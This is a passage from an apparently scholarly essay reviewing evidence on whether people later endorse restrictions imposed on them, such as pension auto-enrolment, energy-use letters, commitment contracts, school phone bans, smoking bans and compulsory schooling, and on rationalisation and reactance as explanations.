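Many surveys that seem to show people later endorsing defaults are opinion polls about policy. In Britain, support for automatic enrolment rose from 63 per cent in 2011 to 77 per cent in 2014, according to the Money and Pensions Service. Even among people who had opted out, 61 per cent approved. They can't have been endorsing their own place in a pension, since they had given it up. They presumably thought the policy was good for other people, or liked having the option to leave.

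Wachner and colleagues cite research on nudges that found people considered help with decisions acceptable or even necessary for others, but an unwanted interference in their own choices. The Danish patients similarly accepted forced admission for others but not for themselves. Polls usually find that most people consider nudges acceptable. A government can use such polls to judge whether a policy will be popular, but they don't measure whether the people it steers are glad of it.

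A few surveys do ask people about their own enrolment. In the survey of 499 people behind PensionBee's *Just 18 percent of savers regret being auto enrolled during the pandemic* (2021), half of those with regrets had run into money difficulties, and the other half were unhappy because their investments had done badly. Actuarial Post's *Just 18 per cent of savers regret being auto enrolled* reports that 75 per cent of people in the same survey were happy to have been enrolled, and 83 per cent thought employers should enrol all workers, whatever their age or earnings. So the general policy was again somewhat more popular than people's own experience of it.

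PensionBee sells pensions, so its survey is weak evidence. The timing is also a problem, because most people enrolled since 2012 are still years from retirement. Those who regretted their investment losses in 2021 may be pleased with the same pension at 67. Others may be content now but later find they saved too little because they assumed the default contribution was enough.

People may also not notice what enrolment costs them. Understanding Society (2025), a British household study, describes research that linked pension records to credit files. In the first 41 months after enrolment, the average employee's pension savings grew by £33 to £39 a month, but unsecured debt grew by £7 a month. Borrowing offset about a fifth of the extra saving. An employee paying interest on a credit card is unlikely to connect the debt to her pension, and may tell an interviewer that she is glad she was enrolled.

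### What households would pay to keep or stop a nudge

Asking people to choose between a nudge and money avoids some of these problems. Allcott and Kessler (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, studied letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours' and suggest ways to save. A gas and electricity company in New York State sent up to four letters to each of about 10,000 households over one winter. It then asked them whether they would rather have more letters or a cheque, and varied the size of the cheque.

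A household might choose, for example, between a $10 cheque and a $9 cheque plus four more letters. A household that took the letters valued them at $1 or more. Other questions offered more money with the letters than without, so households could also show that they would pay to stop them. The company acted on the answers, which gave people a reason to be honest. Allcott and Kessler point out that respondents also knew from experience what the letters were like.

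Households would pay about $2.80 on average for another year of letters, according to *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*, a summary from J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials. One in five would pay at least $9, but 34 per cent would rather not receive the letters even for free. These households could have asked the company to stop, but a count of opt-outs would have missed much of their dislike.

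The comparison with neighbours seems to have been part of the problem. When the survey reminded people of it, they were willing to pay $0.69 less for the letters on average. Heavy energy users were especially likely to say that the letters made them feel guilty or pressured. The letters lowered households' bills, but the money and time they spent to achieve this, along with lost comfort and bad feeling, amounted to about $2.10. Earlier evaluations had mostly ignored these losses.

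Willingness to pay for more letters is an imperfect measure of whether people endorse the earlier ones. Someone who insulated the loft after the first letter may be grateful for it but have no use for a fifth. Still, the method identifies people who dislike a nudge but have done nothing about it, and people who value it but would never sign up. Allcott and Kessler concluded that inertia would keep most households out of an opt-in scheme, including many that would benefit, so they instead trained an algorithm to predict where the letters would do the most good, counting the household's own valuation, the cost of the letters and the pollution avoided. They estimate that targeting those households would double the benefits.

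## Restrictions imposed by others and restrictions chosen in advance

A household can throw away an energy letter it dislikes. In some economics experiments, however, one participant takes options away from another, who can then pay to reward or punish the first. The stakes are small, but the experimenter knows exactly how much the person lost from each restriction, which nobody knows for a hospital admission.

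### How people treat someone who restricted them

Kataria, Levati and Uhl (2014), in *Paternalism with hindsight*, studied how people react to a restriction once they know how it turned out for them. On average, participants punished the person who had restricted them only if the restriction had left them worse off, and they sometimes rewarded that person if it had left them better off. This pattern held after the researchers controlled for whether participants thought the person had meant well.

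People seem to judge the result more than the decision. If a restriction helps 70 people out of 100 and harms 30, the 30 may punish the person who imposed it, even though that person made the same reasonable decision in every case. One person's verdict is therefore poor evidence about a single decision. Over many similar cases luck averages out, and the share of people who approve is some evidence about the policy, provided that they can tell whether it helped them, as they can when the result is a sum of money. Someone who doesn't punish a decision also does not necessarily endorse it.

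In *Do Self-Committers Mind Commitment by Others?*, Uhl (2010) tested whether people who would gladly restrict themselves mind when somebody else does it. Each of 190 students in Jena, Germany, picked a time to collect money the next morning. Arriving between 6.00 and 6.15 earned €17.50, and the payment fell by €1.50 for each later quarter of an hour, down to €4. Students then chose whether to keep the option of turning up later for less money, or to bind themselves to their chosen time and get nothing if they missed it. Of the 188 students in the analysis, 55 (29 per cent) bound themselves.

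Each student also made the same decision for a partner, without knowing what the partner wanted. Finally, students decided whether they would change a partner's €5 payment if the partner had bound them, and if the partner had left them free. They could raise or lower it by up to €2.50, paying 10 cents for every 50 cents of change.

| Student's choice for themselves | Average change to the pay of a partner who bound them | Average change to the pay of a partner who left them free |
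|---|---|---|
| Bound themselves | +€0.49 | +€0.64 |
| Stayed free | −€0.06 | +€1.12 |

Students who had bound themselves didn't resent a partner who bound them, but they rewarded that partner only about as much as one who left them free, even though they had chosen the same restriction themselves. Uhl suggests that they liked the consequences of being bound but also believed that people shouldn't interfere with each other's freedom. Students who wanted to stay free hardly punished a partner who bound them, but withheld the reward they would otherwise have given.

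Students made these decisions the evening before, so the decisions show how people judge a restriction before it takes effect. A student who overslept and lost €13 might have judged it much less favorably at nine the next morning. The restriction was also unusually mild, because it only held students to a time they had picked themselves. Forcing them to come at six would also have imposed someone else's goal on them.

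Experiments with small stakes are good for separating motives, because the experimenter can change who imposes a restriction while keeping its consequences the same. But they are poor evidence of how strongly people will feel when more is at stake. Students who won't pay 10 cents to punish interference with their alarm clocks might not tolerate interference with their bodies.

### Whose preferences a restriction reflects

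The Jena students were paid according to how their partners judged them, so they had an incentive to guess what their partners wanted. Even so, 47 per cent of those who bound themselves also bound their partner, compared with 14 per cent of those who stayed free. Binding a partner was usually a bad guess. On the averages in the table, a student could expect about 10 cents extra for doing so, compared with about 98 cents for leaving the partner free.

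Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, studied this kind of projection in more detail. They asked 303 people in Cologne to decide which options a later participant, the chooser, would have. One menu looked like this:

- €15 in six months;
- €2 today and €12 in six months;
- €4 today and €2 in six months.

Taking more today meant getting less overall. The interveners could remove any options as long as they left one, and removing options didn't affect their own pay. They could also write the chooser a message or mark an option as inadvisable, so they didn't need to remove an option just to express an opinion about it. Choosers ranked all three options without knowing which were available, so a restriction could only change what they received, not spare them temptation or effort.

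Interveners removed the least patient option 33 per cent of the time and the most patient one 5 per cent of the time. About 38 per cent of interveners never removed anything. When interveners did remove something, they said the smaller menu was better for the chooser in 65 per cent of cases and worse in about a quarter. Most restrictions were therefore well meant, but some were not paternalistic even by the intervener's own account.

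Interveners seem to have disapproved of impatience in general. An economist might defend their restrictions as a cure for *present bias*, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards. If that had been their aim, they should have removed impatient options less often when the researchers delayed every payment by a week, because no option then offered immediate money. They removed them at least as often as before.

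The results fit the idea that interveners treat their own preferences as right for everybody. Ambuehl and colleagues had measured the interveners' own patience online several days earlier. Among people who ever removed an option, the most patient capped what choosers could take today about €1 lower than the least patient did. The average cap was about €3. If interveners had instead wanted to protect others from their own mistakes, such as spending money too soon, the least patient would have set the lowest caps. Patience did not predict whether people intervened.

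Interveners were stricter with impatient choosers who said they often regretted their decisions than with those who said they were happy as they were. But when they had to guess what choosers would do, they assumed others were like themselves. The least patient interveners expected choosers to take about €1.30 more today than the most patient ones did. As a result, patient interveners often restricted more people than they realised. In the most patient quarter, 30 per cent underestimated how many choosers their limits would affect, compared with 9 per cent in the least patient quarter.

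Telling interveners what the person wants only partly solves the problem. In an experiment reported in *Knowledge and Freedom*, Grossmann (2024) told interveners whether the chooser preferred a lottery or a safe payment. They used this information, but gave their own preference about as much weight. They also favoured the safe payment beyond what the two preferences would explain. When intervener and chooser both preferred the safe payment, interveners imposed it in 80 per cent of cases, but when both preferred the lottery, they imposed the lottery in only 52 per cent. Grossmann suggests that people may find it easier to impose an option that nobody could regret. Emergency doctors who admit patients when in doubt may do so for the same reason. An intervener who avoids complaints in this way may still give people something other than what they would endorse.

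How much the chooser knew did make a large difference. When choosers fully understood the odds, the rate of intervention fell by more than 60 per cent. Most interveners were willing to inform choosers when they could. The minority who kept choosers uninformed were more likely to intervene, and about 3 per cent of participants seemed to withhold information so that the chooser's ignorance would justify overruling him.

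### Correcting a mistake or taking over the choice

Even people who know exactly what someone would want if better informed are often unwilling to impose it. *Free to Fail?* (Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments with more than 14,000 Americans. Participants read about a real person who was about to choose a gamble, with an even chance of $10 or nothing, over a certain $4. The person was mistaken about the odds and would have chosen the $4 if they had known them. Some participants could tell the person the correct odds, while others could only override the choice and give the person the $4.

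In the first experiment, 86 to 88 per cent were willing to inform the person, but only 30 to 34 per cent were willing to take over. Both interventions led to the same payment, so doubts about the result can't explain the gap. It made little difference whether the person had miscalculated the odds or received false information. Political affiliation hardly mattered either, although the University of Bergen's *Paternalistic preferences in the United States* reports that Republican-leaning participants were especially sceptical of government restrictions.

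The second experiment added a group who had to pick an option for the person instead of leaving the choice open. About 70 per cent of them picked the $4. Comparing the groups, Bartling and colleagues estimate that 34 per cent of Americans want to help people get what they would prefer but won't remove their freedom to choose. Another 35 per cent would help even if it removed that freedom. A further 18 per cent would not help people get what they would prefer, because they disagree with them about what is good for them. Their view has some basis, since the gamble pays $5 on average.

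This "soft" intervention corresponds to a warning, so the result shows support for correcting people's mistakes but provides little evidence about defaults. The preference for soft over hard measures seems widespread. Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues, in *Paternalism Across the World*, found it in a survey experiment with about 60,000 people in 58 countries, although its strength varied greatly.

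The people subject to intervention have similar preferences. Bartling and Srinivasan (2025), in *Paternalistic Interventions*, had Americans choose between two bonuses, one described so obscurely that they might pick the smaller by mistake. Under the experiment's plan (Bartling and Srinivasan, 2024), another participant could then either point out the larger bonus or select it for them. People were more willing to accept information than to be overruled, and more willing to accept either if they thought they were likely to make mistakes. Giving them the right to refuse the intervention also made them more likely to want it.

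The override in this experiment could only bring people more money, yet some still preferred to risk making their own mistake. Their free-text answers suggest that they disliked losing control. An intervener who considers only the money would therefore overestimate how welcome the help is.

### Restrictions that people choose for themselves

People who restrict themselves avoid the problem of projection, because the preference they enforce is their own. A *commitment device* is a restriction that a person places on their own future choices, such as a savings account that they can't draw on until a set date or, in medicine, a self-binding directive. People often don't reliably know which restrictions they will later be glad of, which makes demand for these devices weaker evidence for imposing similar restrictions on others.

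Many people want to restrict their own choices in advance. Uhl describes a Philippine bank that offered an account with restricted withdrawals to a random selection of current and former clients. Almost 30 per cent opened one, which is close to the share of Jena students who bound themselves. But people who choose their own restrictions don't always choose the most effective ones. In a study by Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002) that Uhl also describes, students who set their own binding deadlines for three pieces of coursework got better marks as a result, but students whose lecturers imposed evenly spaced deadlines did better still. The researchers did not ask students how they felt about the imposed deadlines, so we don't know whether anyone endorsed them.

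Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers in the Philippines a stricter contract. Those who signed paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. They got the money back if they passed, and it went to charity if they failed. Only 11 per cent of the smokers signed up, and about two thirds of those failed and lost their deposits. Yet the offer raised the share of all smokers who passed the test by 3 percentage points, and the effect persisted in surprise tests after a year.

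John (2020), in *When Commitment Fails*, found similarly mixed results in a Philippine savings scheme. Clients promised to make regular deposits and chose their own penalty for stopping. Average savings rose, but 55 per cent of those who signed up broke the contract and paid the penalty. The best explanation was that the penalties they had chosen were too small.

A weak penalty can be worse than none. Suppose a woman expects that the temptation to skip a deposit will be worth 40 pesos to her, so she agrees to a penalty of 50, which should be enough to stop her. The temptation turns out to be worth 100, so she skips the deposit and pays the penalty as well. A penalty of 150 would have made her save, and without a contract she would have kept her 50 pesos. She asked for the restriction because she knew she would be tempted, but she underestimated how strongly.

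People who misjudge themselves more badly may not ask to be restricted at all. In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020) let customers of a grocery delivery programme choose food in advance and then change their order when it arrived. The researchers later offered to make the advance order binding, and about half accepted. Customers who had changed their orders were less likely to accept than those who had kept to them without being bound.

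Some demand for commitment may not reflect a considered wish. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered 1,248 gym members a choice between money with no conditions and a contract that paid the same amount only if they exercised often enough. Many chose the contract, and they did exercise more. The researchers also offered contracts that paid only if members went to the gym *less* often. About half of the people who took a contract to go more also took one to go less. A self-control problem can't explain wanting both, so some of them were probably confused, trying to please the researchers, or inclined to say yes.

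Carrera and colleagues also gave some members information that made them more aware of how far they fell short of their own plans. This reduced demand for the contracts, presumably because members realised they might skip the gym anyway and lose the money. Demand should have risen if people wanted commitment because they understood their weakness. The researchers estimate that offering the contracts left members worse off overall, even though they exercised more.

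A person can also predict her own weakness correctly but fail to foresee other events. Someone who has locked up her savings to keep from spending them, for example, can't use them to repair a leaking roof. This is a reason to allow exceptions, but when she is tempted, she may argue that an exception applies.

Advance choices still have value. Uhl (2011) compared people who moved from a calm state to an impulsive one with people who moved the other way. When people could bind themselves to their first choice, those who started out impulsive misjudged what they would want once calm, but there was no sign that those who started out calm made the opposite mistake. This supports giving a calm request more weight than an impulsive one, but it doesn't show that calm people know how strong a restriction they need.

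People who fail to meet their goal don't necessarily regret the restriction, either. A smoker who lost her deposit may be glad she tried, and one who quit may think she would have managed without the contract. To find out whether people endorse a restriction, researchers have to ask them after they have lived with it, and preferably compare their answers with those of similar people who were not restricted.

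### Four weeks without Facebook

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, came close to doing this. Before the 2018 American midterm elections, they asked 2,743 Facebook users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was about $100. The researchers then paid a randomly chosen portion of the 61 per cent who would do it for less than $102 to deactivate, and the rest of that group carried on as usual.

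Deactivating Facebook freed up about an hour a day, and people spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. They followed the news less closely and became slightly happier. Afterwards, about 80 per cent agreed that deactivation had been good for them. Several weeks later they were still using Facebook over a fifth less than the comparison group, although they were free to go back.

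The researchers then asked both groups how much they would need to be paid to stay off Facebook for the next four weeks. People who had just spent four weeks without it asked for up to 14 per cent less. Because deactivation was randomly assigned, the difference must come from the experience of being off Facebook. This result is harder to dismiss than the 80 per cent figure, which may include people who were just agreeing with the question or justifying a deal they had already accepted.

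But the price fell by only 14 per cent, and many people who said that the break had been good for them still wanted substantial payment to repeat it. They may have been giving in to habit, or they may have valued Facebook for things that a question about what was "good for them" did not cover, such as keeping up with distant friends. If a company had blocked their accounts because 80 per cent said the break was good for them, it would have taken away something they still wanted a lot of money to give up.

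No one had overridden these users' choices either. They agreed to leave Facebook for money, and the experiment excluded the 39 per cent who wanted $102 or more, who were presumably the most attached to it. A compulsory break would override those people most severely, and the 80 per cent figure doesn't measure how many of them would later be glad of it.

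## Bans and mandates: opinion before and after

Unlike the Facebook experiment, a school phone ban can't leave out the people who would mind most. It applies to students who would pay a lot to keep their phones as well as to those who are relieved to be rid of them.

A ban also changes what everyone else does, which affects what it means to approve of it. Suppose a student rates her school day out of 10 like this:

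| | Classmates have phones | Classmates have no phones |
|---|---|---|
| She has her phone | 5 | 8 |
| She has no phone | 2 | 7 |

The student is better off with her phone whatever her classmates do, so she will keep it if the school lets her choose. But she prefers a school where nobody has a phone (7) to one where everybody does (5), so she can sincerely support a ban. Her support doesn't imply that keeping her phone was a mistake, whereas a patient who later says that doctors were right to admit her usually implies that her refusal was one. If a teacher took the student's support as a reason to confiscate only her phone, she would be worse off (2).

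Many bans also protect third parties. A smoking ban in pubs protects the staff, and to that extent it isn't an override. A smoker who approves of the ban may be thinking of the staff.

Finally, a school that bans phones has no students who wanted to keep their phones and were allowed to, so researchers have no comparison group within the school. They have to look at other schools, or persuade institutions to ban phones in some classes and not in others.

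### A randomised phone ban

*Removing Phones from Classrooms Improves Academic Performance* (Sungu, Choudhury and Bjerre-Nielsen, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a classroom phone ban among 16,955 students at ten higher education institutions in Odisha, India, in spring 2024. According to the online magazine Silicon Canals, the researchers randomly assigned whole cohorts, meaning students in the same department and semester. Some cohorts had to put their phones in a wooden box at the start of every lecture, and the others carried on as usual.

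The ban raised grades by an average of 0.086 standard deviations, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A new RCT on banning smartphones in the classroom*. That would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Students with lower grades beforehand gained roughly twice as much. Other analyses of the data gave average gains between 0.034 and 0.112 standard deviations.

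According to the abstract, students who had lived under the ban were also "substantially more supportive" of restrictions, saw more benefit in them and were less likely to want unrestricted access. The researchers had planned to survey students before the trial but couldn't in time, so they compared students who had experienced the ban with students who hadn't. Random assignment makes this comparison fair and much better evidence than American surveys. The Center for Digital Thriving's *Behind the Bans* (2026), for example, reports that high school students are more likely to support restrictions if their own school has a ban, but that may be because schools find it easier to introduce bans where students don't mind them.

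Greater support is not the same as later endorsement. If support rose from 20 to 40 per cent after a ban, most students would still not support it. And without a survey before the ban, researchers cannot identify the students who objected and calculate what share of them later changed their minds.

Sungu told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that "resistance declines once students experience the benefits firsthand." The benefit students noticed was probably a calmer room, since the gain in grades was too small for any student to notice. In 7,797 unannounced spot checks, observers saw less chatter in the classes without phones, and teachers there spent less time on their own phones. A student would get most of that benefit if the school collected her classmates' phones but let her keep hers.

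Students in the phone-free classes also reported slightly more fear of missing out, and their overall well-being did not change. Sungu suggests the fear might fade under a broader ban: "If everyone's phone is away, there's less happening to miss." If so, a phone ban could be easier to live with when it applies to everyone than when it applies to one person.

The rule was mild, however. It applied to adults, and only during lectures, after which they got their phones back. The researchers had also hoped to include 18 institutions, and those that completed the trial may have been better than the others at running a ban.

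### Locked pouches and when to ask

Allcott, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of School Phone Bans*, studied a stricter rule for younger students. Thousands of American schools now make students seal their phones on arrival in magnetically locked pouches, which they carry but can't open until they leave. The researchers compared changes at middle and high schools that adopted pouches in the 2023 to 2025 school years with changes at similar schools that did not. The pouches clearly reduced phone use. Teachers surveyed at schools that had switched to pouches estimated that the share of students using phones in class for personal reasons had fallen from 61 to 13 per cent.

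| Outcome | First year | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Students' well-being | Down about 0.2 standard deviations | Up 0.16 by the third year |
| Suspensions | Up about 16 per cent | No clear effect |
| Test scores | Close to zero | Close to zero |

The researchers could rule out an average gain in test scores over all three years of more than about 0.008 standard deviations, a tenth of the Indian estimate for grades. Maths scores rose slightly at high schools, while scores at middle schools fell by even less.

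If students' approval follows their well-being, a principal who surveys them in the first year, when they are least happy, will find much lower approval than one who waits until the third year. The figures don't show that any particular school went through both the fall and the recovery, so we can't assume the later answer is more trustworthy because students have adjusted by then.

The fall came mainly from schools that adopted pouches recently, and the recovery from schools that adopted them early. Suppose that well-being at the early schools doesn't change in the first year and rises by 5 points by the third. At an equal number of late schools, it falls by 10 points in the first year, the only year observed so far. The average effect is then a fall of 5 points in the first year and a rise of 5 points in the third, although no school fell and then recovered. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge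 that they can't fully separate adjustment from differences between the groups of schools. The average effect they found on well-being across all schools and years was negative, but it could be due to chance.

The student body also changes. By the third year of a ban, two thirds of the students at a three-year middle school, and half of those at a four-year high school, arrived after it began. They have never been allowed phones at that school, so they have less to miss. Approval could therefore rise even if no student changed their mind. Later students' approval also doesn't show that the ban was good for students who were in their final year when the pouches arrived, since they got the worst of the disruption and left before any improvement.

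*A year later, what teens tell us about school cellphone bans* (Silver, Rapaport and Polikoff, 2026) gives a better idea of how views develop, because it reports answers from a national American panel of teenagers at two points in one school year, October 2025 and May 2026. The share who said their school's phone rules made them less happy fell from 48 to 27 per cent, but most of that shift was towards saying the rules had no effect. Across all the questions about how the rules affected them, the share reporting a benefit hardly changed.

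Chwang, who defines consent after the event as not minding, could count this as a success for the bans. But it does not show endorsement in the ordinary sense, because a teenager who has stopped minding a rule need not think the school was right to impose it. The rule had also weakened over the year, as the share of students who ever used their phones in core classes rose from 28 to 42 per cent. Some may have minded less because they had learned to get round the rule. But when Silver and colleagues checked this, students whose teachers had become less strict did not differ noticeably from the rest in how their views changed.

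### Whom to ask

In February 2026, Allcott and colleagues had Gallup ask 1,801 parent-child pairs to imagine that schools required locked pouches all day. The answers run from −1 (things would get worse, or the person opposes pouches) to 1 (things would improve, or the person supports them).

| Average answer | Parents | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on test scores | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Effect on students' relationships | 0.46 | 0.14 |
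| Effect on students' mental health | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Support for pouches | 0.37 | −0.35 |

On average, the students opposed pouches even though they expected to benefit somewhat from them. Perhaps they value their phones for other reasons, or object to being forced. Evidence that pouches make students happier wouldn't necessarily change their minds, because they already expected that. Only 8 per cent said their school used pouches, so most were predicting their reaction to a rule they had never lived under.

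Parents don't have to live under the rule either, and they may not know how it works in practice. In the panel survey, 44 per cent of teenagers said that teachers had become less strict about phones over the year, but only 13 per cent of the adults who lived with them had noticed. Teachers see the effects every day, and at schools that switched to pouches, the share satisfied with the phone policy rose from 26 to 75 per cent. But they are partly judging how much easier their own work has become.

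The general public is even less directly affected by the bans. According to Pew Research Center (2026), support for all-day phone bans among American adults rose from 36 per cent in 2024 to 48 per cent in 2026, as such bans spread. That increase matters to politicians, but the bans don't apply to the adults surveyed.

Surveys of teenagers disagree widely about school phone bans. K-12 Dive, an education news site, reports a Pew poll in which 41 per cent of teenagers supported banning phones in class and 17 per cent supported banning them all day. The Center for Digital Thriving cites another survey in which 64 per cent of high school students supported a ban in class. Saavedra, Rapaport and Silver (2026), in *Survey*, found that 76 per cent of teenagers preferred some kind of restriction, up from 60 per cent in a survey a year earlier. They suggest that teenagers might be getting used to the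 rules, but concede that the increase might only reflect differences between the surveys. The second explanation seems at least as likely, since their figure is 35 points higher than Pew's figure for a ban in class. Comparing opinion before and after a ban is of little use unless both surveys use the same question.

Students may also judge the ban separately from how staff enforce it, as psychiatric patients judge their admission separately from the use of force on the ward. The Center for Digital Thriving interviewed 61 people aged 14 to 22. Some were enthusiastic about talking to each other more, but others described an escalating contest over enforcement that damaged trust between students and staff, or worried that they couldn't reach their families in an emergency.

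### Smoking bans and cigarette taxes

Ireland banned smoking in enclosed workplaces, including pubs, in March 2004. Fong, Hyland and colleagues surveyed Irish smokers shortly before the ban and again several months after it (*Reductions in tobacco smoke pollution and increases in support for smoke-free public places*, 2006). The share who supported a total ban rose from 13 to 46 per cent for pubs and from 45 to 77 per cent for restaurants.

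After the ban, 83 per cent of the smokers also said that the law was good or very good. At least 37 per cent of the smokers therefore liked the law without supporting its most contested part, the total ban in pubs. A campaigner could truthfully say that five in six smokers approved of the law, or that most still did not want a total ban in pubs. Neither figure measures whether smokers thought the law was good for them personally. More relevantly, 46 per cent said the law had made them more likely to quit, although some of them may not have wanted that push.

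Scotland followed with its own ban in 2006, and about 265 bar workers there answered the same questions before and after it.

| Bar workers who agreed that ... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| they supported the ban | 68% | 78% |
| it would harm (had harmed) pubs' business | 51% | 19% |
| it was needed to protect workers' health | 78% | 81% |
| it would encourage (had encouraged) smokers to quit | 69% | 59% |
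| it was unfair on smokers | 29% | 21% |

Bar workers' support for the ban grew even though fewer of them believed it benefited smokers. They seem to have been reassured about trade, and most had thought from the start that the ban protected their own health. Their growing support is therefore not evidence that smokers are better off when others restrict them.

A tax is weaker than a ban because people can still smoke if they pay, but it lets researchers study smokers' own welfare. Gruber and Mullainathan (2005), in *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?*, matched cigarette taxes in the United States and Canada to surveys of happiness. They used people's characteristics to predict who was likely to smoke, rather than comparing smokers before and after a tax rise, because a rise makes some people quit and so changes who counts as a smoker. In both countries, the people likely to smoke became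 happier relative to everyone else when taxes went up.

A smoker who wants to quit but keeps giving in might welcome a higher price for the same reason that others sign up for a commitment device. But people who are likely to smoke are also likely to live with smokers, so some may have been happier because someone else in the house had cut down. The surveys also didn't measure opinions of the tax, and a woman who quit because of the price could be happier and still think the government was wrong to raise it.

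### An extra year at school

Laws that keep teenagers in school resemble individual overrides more closely than smoking bans do, because one of their main aims is to benefit the people they bind. They can also be studied over a much longer period. Britain raised its school leaving age from 14 to 15 in 1947, and the people affected have since finished their working lives.

Oreopoulos (2007), in *Do dropouts drop out too soon?*, used changes like this in Britain, Canada and the United States. People slightly too old for a new law could leave school earlier than people slightly younger, but the two groups were otherwise much alike. Like the comparison of strict and lenient doctors in Pittsburgh, this one isolates the effect on people who did something only because they were made to. Oreopoulos estimated that an extra year of compulsory schooling raised lifetime wealth by about 15 per cent. People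 who had to stay were also less likely to be unemployed, in poor health or unhappy later.

If the gains are that large, it is puzzling that so many teenagers wanted to leave school. They may have given too little weight to the distant future, which is the usual argument for overruling them. The gains may also be smaller than they look. Devereux and Hart (2010), in *Forced to be Rich?*, re-examined the British reform and found much smaller effects on earnings, and none for women.

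The effect on happiness also does not measure endorsement, because nobody asked these people whether the law had been right to keep them in school. They might not have been able to say. A woman who had to stay until she was 15 remembers spending a year in a classroom when she wanted to be earning, but she doesn't know how her life would have gone if she had left at 14. She could be happier because of the law and still resent it, or be grateful for the extra year even if it made no difference to her happiness.

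## Why views change: new information, recovered judgement or rationalisation

Someone who was forced to stay in school might later approve because she has learned what the extra year was worth, or only because people tend to accept what they can't change. She would give an interviewer the same answer in either case. But if she has only come to accept what happened, her approval is no reason to make other students stay.

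### Five routes from objection to approval

Suppose a mountain guide refuses to take a client on to the summit, for her own safety. She has saved for years for this climb and is furious. A year later she says he was right. She could have come to that view in at least five ways.

*She learned how things turned out.* That evening she watched from the hut as a storm hit the ridge where she would have been. Her approval is good evidence that turning back had the better result and, if the guide could have foreseen the storm, that the decision was right. But people rarely see what would have happened otherwise. A patient who leaves hospital feeling better, for example, doesn't know whether she would have recovered at home.

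*She recovered from a temporary state.* Altitude sickness had muddled her thinking, and lower down she considered the same facts with a clear head. This is the best kind of evidence, because her judgement improved and nothing else changed. But we need some sign other than her approval that her judgement has returned, or the reasoning is circular. The Maudsley researchers assessed patients' capacity separately, and approval was twice as common among those who had regained it.

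*She got used to it.* Her disappointment faded, which shows that the refusal hurt her less than she expected. That matters if the guide was weighing the harm of refusing, but it doesn't show that she gained anything, because she would probably also have got used to a lasting injury, such as losing a toe to frostbite.

*She rationalised it.* She came to see the guide's refusal more favourably because it had happened, without any new evidence in its favour, and now tells people that the view from the top is overrated. Her approval is no evidence that the guide was right, because she might have come to feel the same way if he had turned back out of laziness.

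*The experience gave her new values.* With a week to spare, she helped at a school in the valley, stayed on to teach there, and no longer cares much about summits. By her present values, the refusal was the best thing that ever happened to her, even though it denied her what she wanted most at the time.

A person's view can change for more than one of these reasons. For example, students who supported phone restrictions more after living under them may have noticed a calmer classroom, got used to the rule, or both.

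People's stated reasons don't reliably show whether new information, recovered judgement or rationalisation changed their view. The psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the one they had rejected. Most didn't notice the swap, and went on to explain a choice they had never made, an effect called *choice blindness*. In later experiments, people who had accepted the wrong face tended to prefer it when they chose again. Someone whom the police took to hospital will probably remember refusing to go, but her explanation of why she now approves could be just as unreliable.

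People also seem to justify choices they made themselves. Since the 1950s, psychologists have found that people who choose between two items they rated similarly later rate the chosen one higher and the rejected one lower. Part of this change is only apparent, because someone who rates a toaster and a kettle equally may have slightly preferred the toaster all along. Choosing it then reveals her preference and perhaps also strengthens it. Any remaining effect should mostly make people who *got their way* gladder, since they are the ones with a choice to defend.

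### Approval that arrives within days

One way to detect rationalisation is to survey people just before and just after an expected change. In the few days between surveys, people learn little new information and have hardly any time to get used to the change. Laurin (2018) did this three times in *Inaugurating Rationalization*.

San Francisco banned plastic water bottles in 2014. Laurin surveyed 29 residents the day before the ban took effect and 50 in the week after, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*. The second group thought the ban less inconvenient and less of a threat to people's rights. But the samples were small, and the second group may have minded the ban less from the start.

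The next study followed 248 smokers in Ontario, which in 2015 banned smoking in public parks and on bar and restaurant patios. Laurin first asked them all how often they smoked in these places, then asked 127 of them again two days before the ban and the other 121 two days after it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* reports that the smokers asked before the ban gave the same frequency as they had originally, while those asked afterwards claimed to have smoked there less than they had first said. Laurin thinks they adjusted their memories to make the law less upsetting. They may also have been embarrassed to admit to something now illegal. Either explanation is another reason to record people's objections when they make them.

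The largest study asked 621 Americans about Donald Trump in December 2016, shortly before his inauguration and just after it. Nearly twice as many people became more positive after the inauguration as became more negative. The shift appeared even among people who said they had learned nothing new about him and who disapproved of his performance at the inauguration. That makes new information an unlikely explanation, although people don't always notice what has influenced them.

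None of these changes resembles forcing treatment on someone, so the studies are better evidence that rationalisation happens than of how much approval it produces among overridden people. Laurin argues that people rationalise a situation when it feels real to them, which happens when it is certain, present and inescapable. A locked ward meets all three conditions, whereas an employee can leave a default pension plan at any time. If Laurin is right, people's later approval may be least trustworthy when the override was most forceful.

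Some evidence counts against rationalisation as the explanation for psychiatric patients' changed views. The American patients who came to believe that they had needed hospital still felt just as coerced as before. If they had been trying to make peace with their admission, they would presumably have come to see it as less coercive too.

Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025), in *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*, propose a different cause, *reactance*, which is the resistance people feel when something restricts their freedom. In survey data on 49,674 people and six experiments with 4,629 people, they found more reactance to planned policies than to policies already in force. The surveys covered workplace smoking bans in Europe, seat belt laws in the United States and lower speed limits in the Netherlands, according to the Technical University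 of Munich's *Why people reject new rules* (2025).

In the experiments, people in Britain and Germany considered measures such as a vaccine mandate or a tax on meat. Half read that the measure was about to start, and the other half read that it had been in place for a year. Since nobody had lived under these rules, the difference between the groups can't come from getting used to them or experiencing their benefits. Some participants may have treated the rule's lasting a year as a kind of new information, reasoning that it couldn't have been a disaster.

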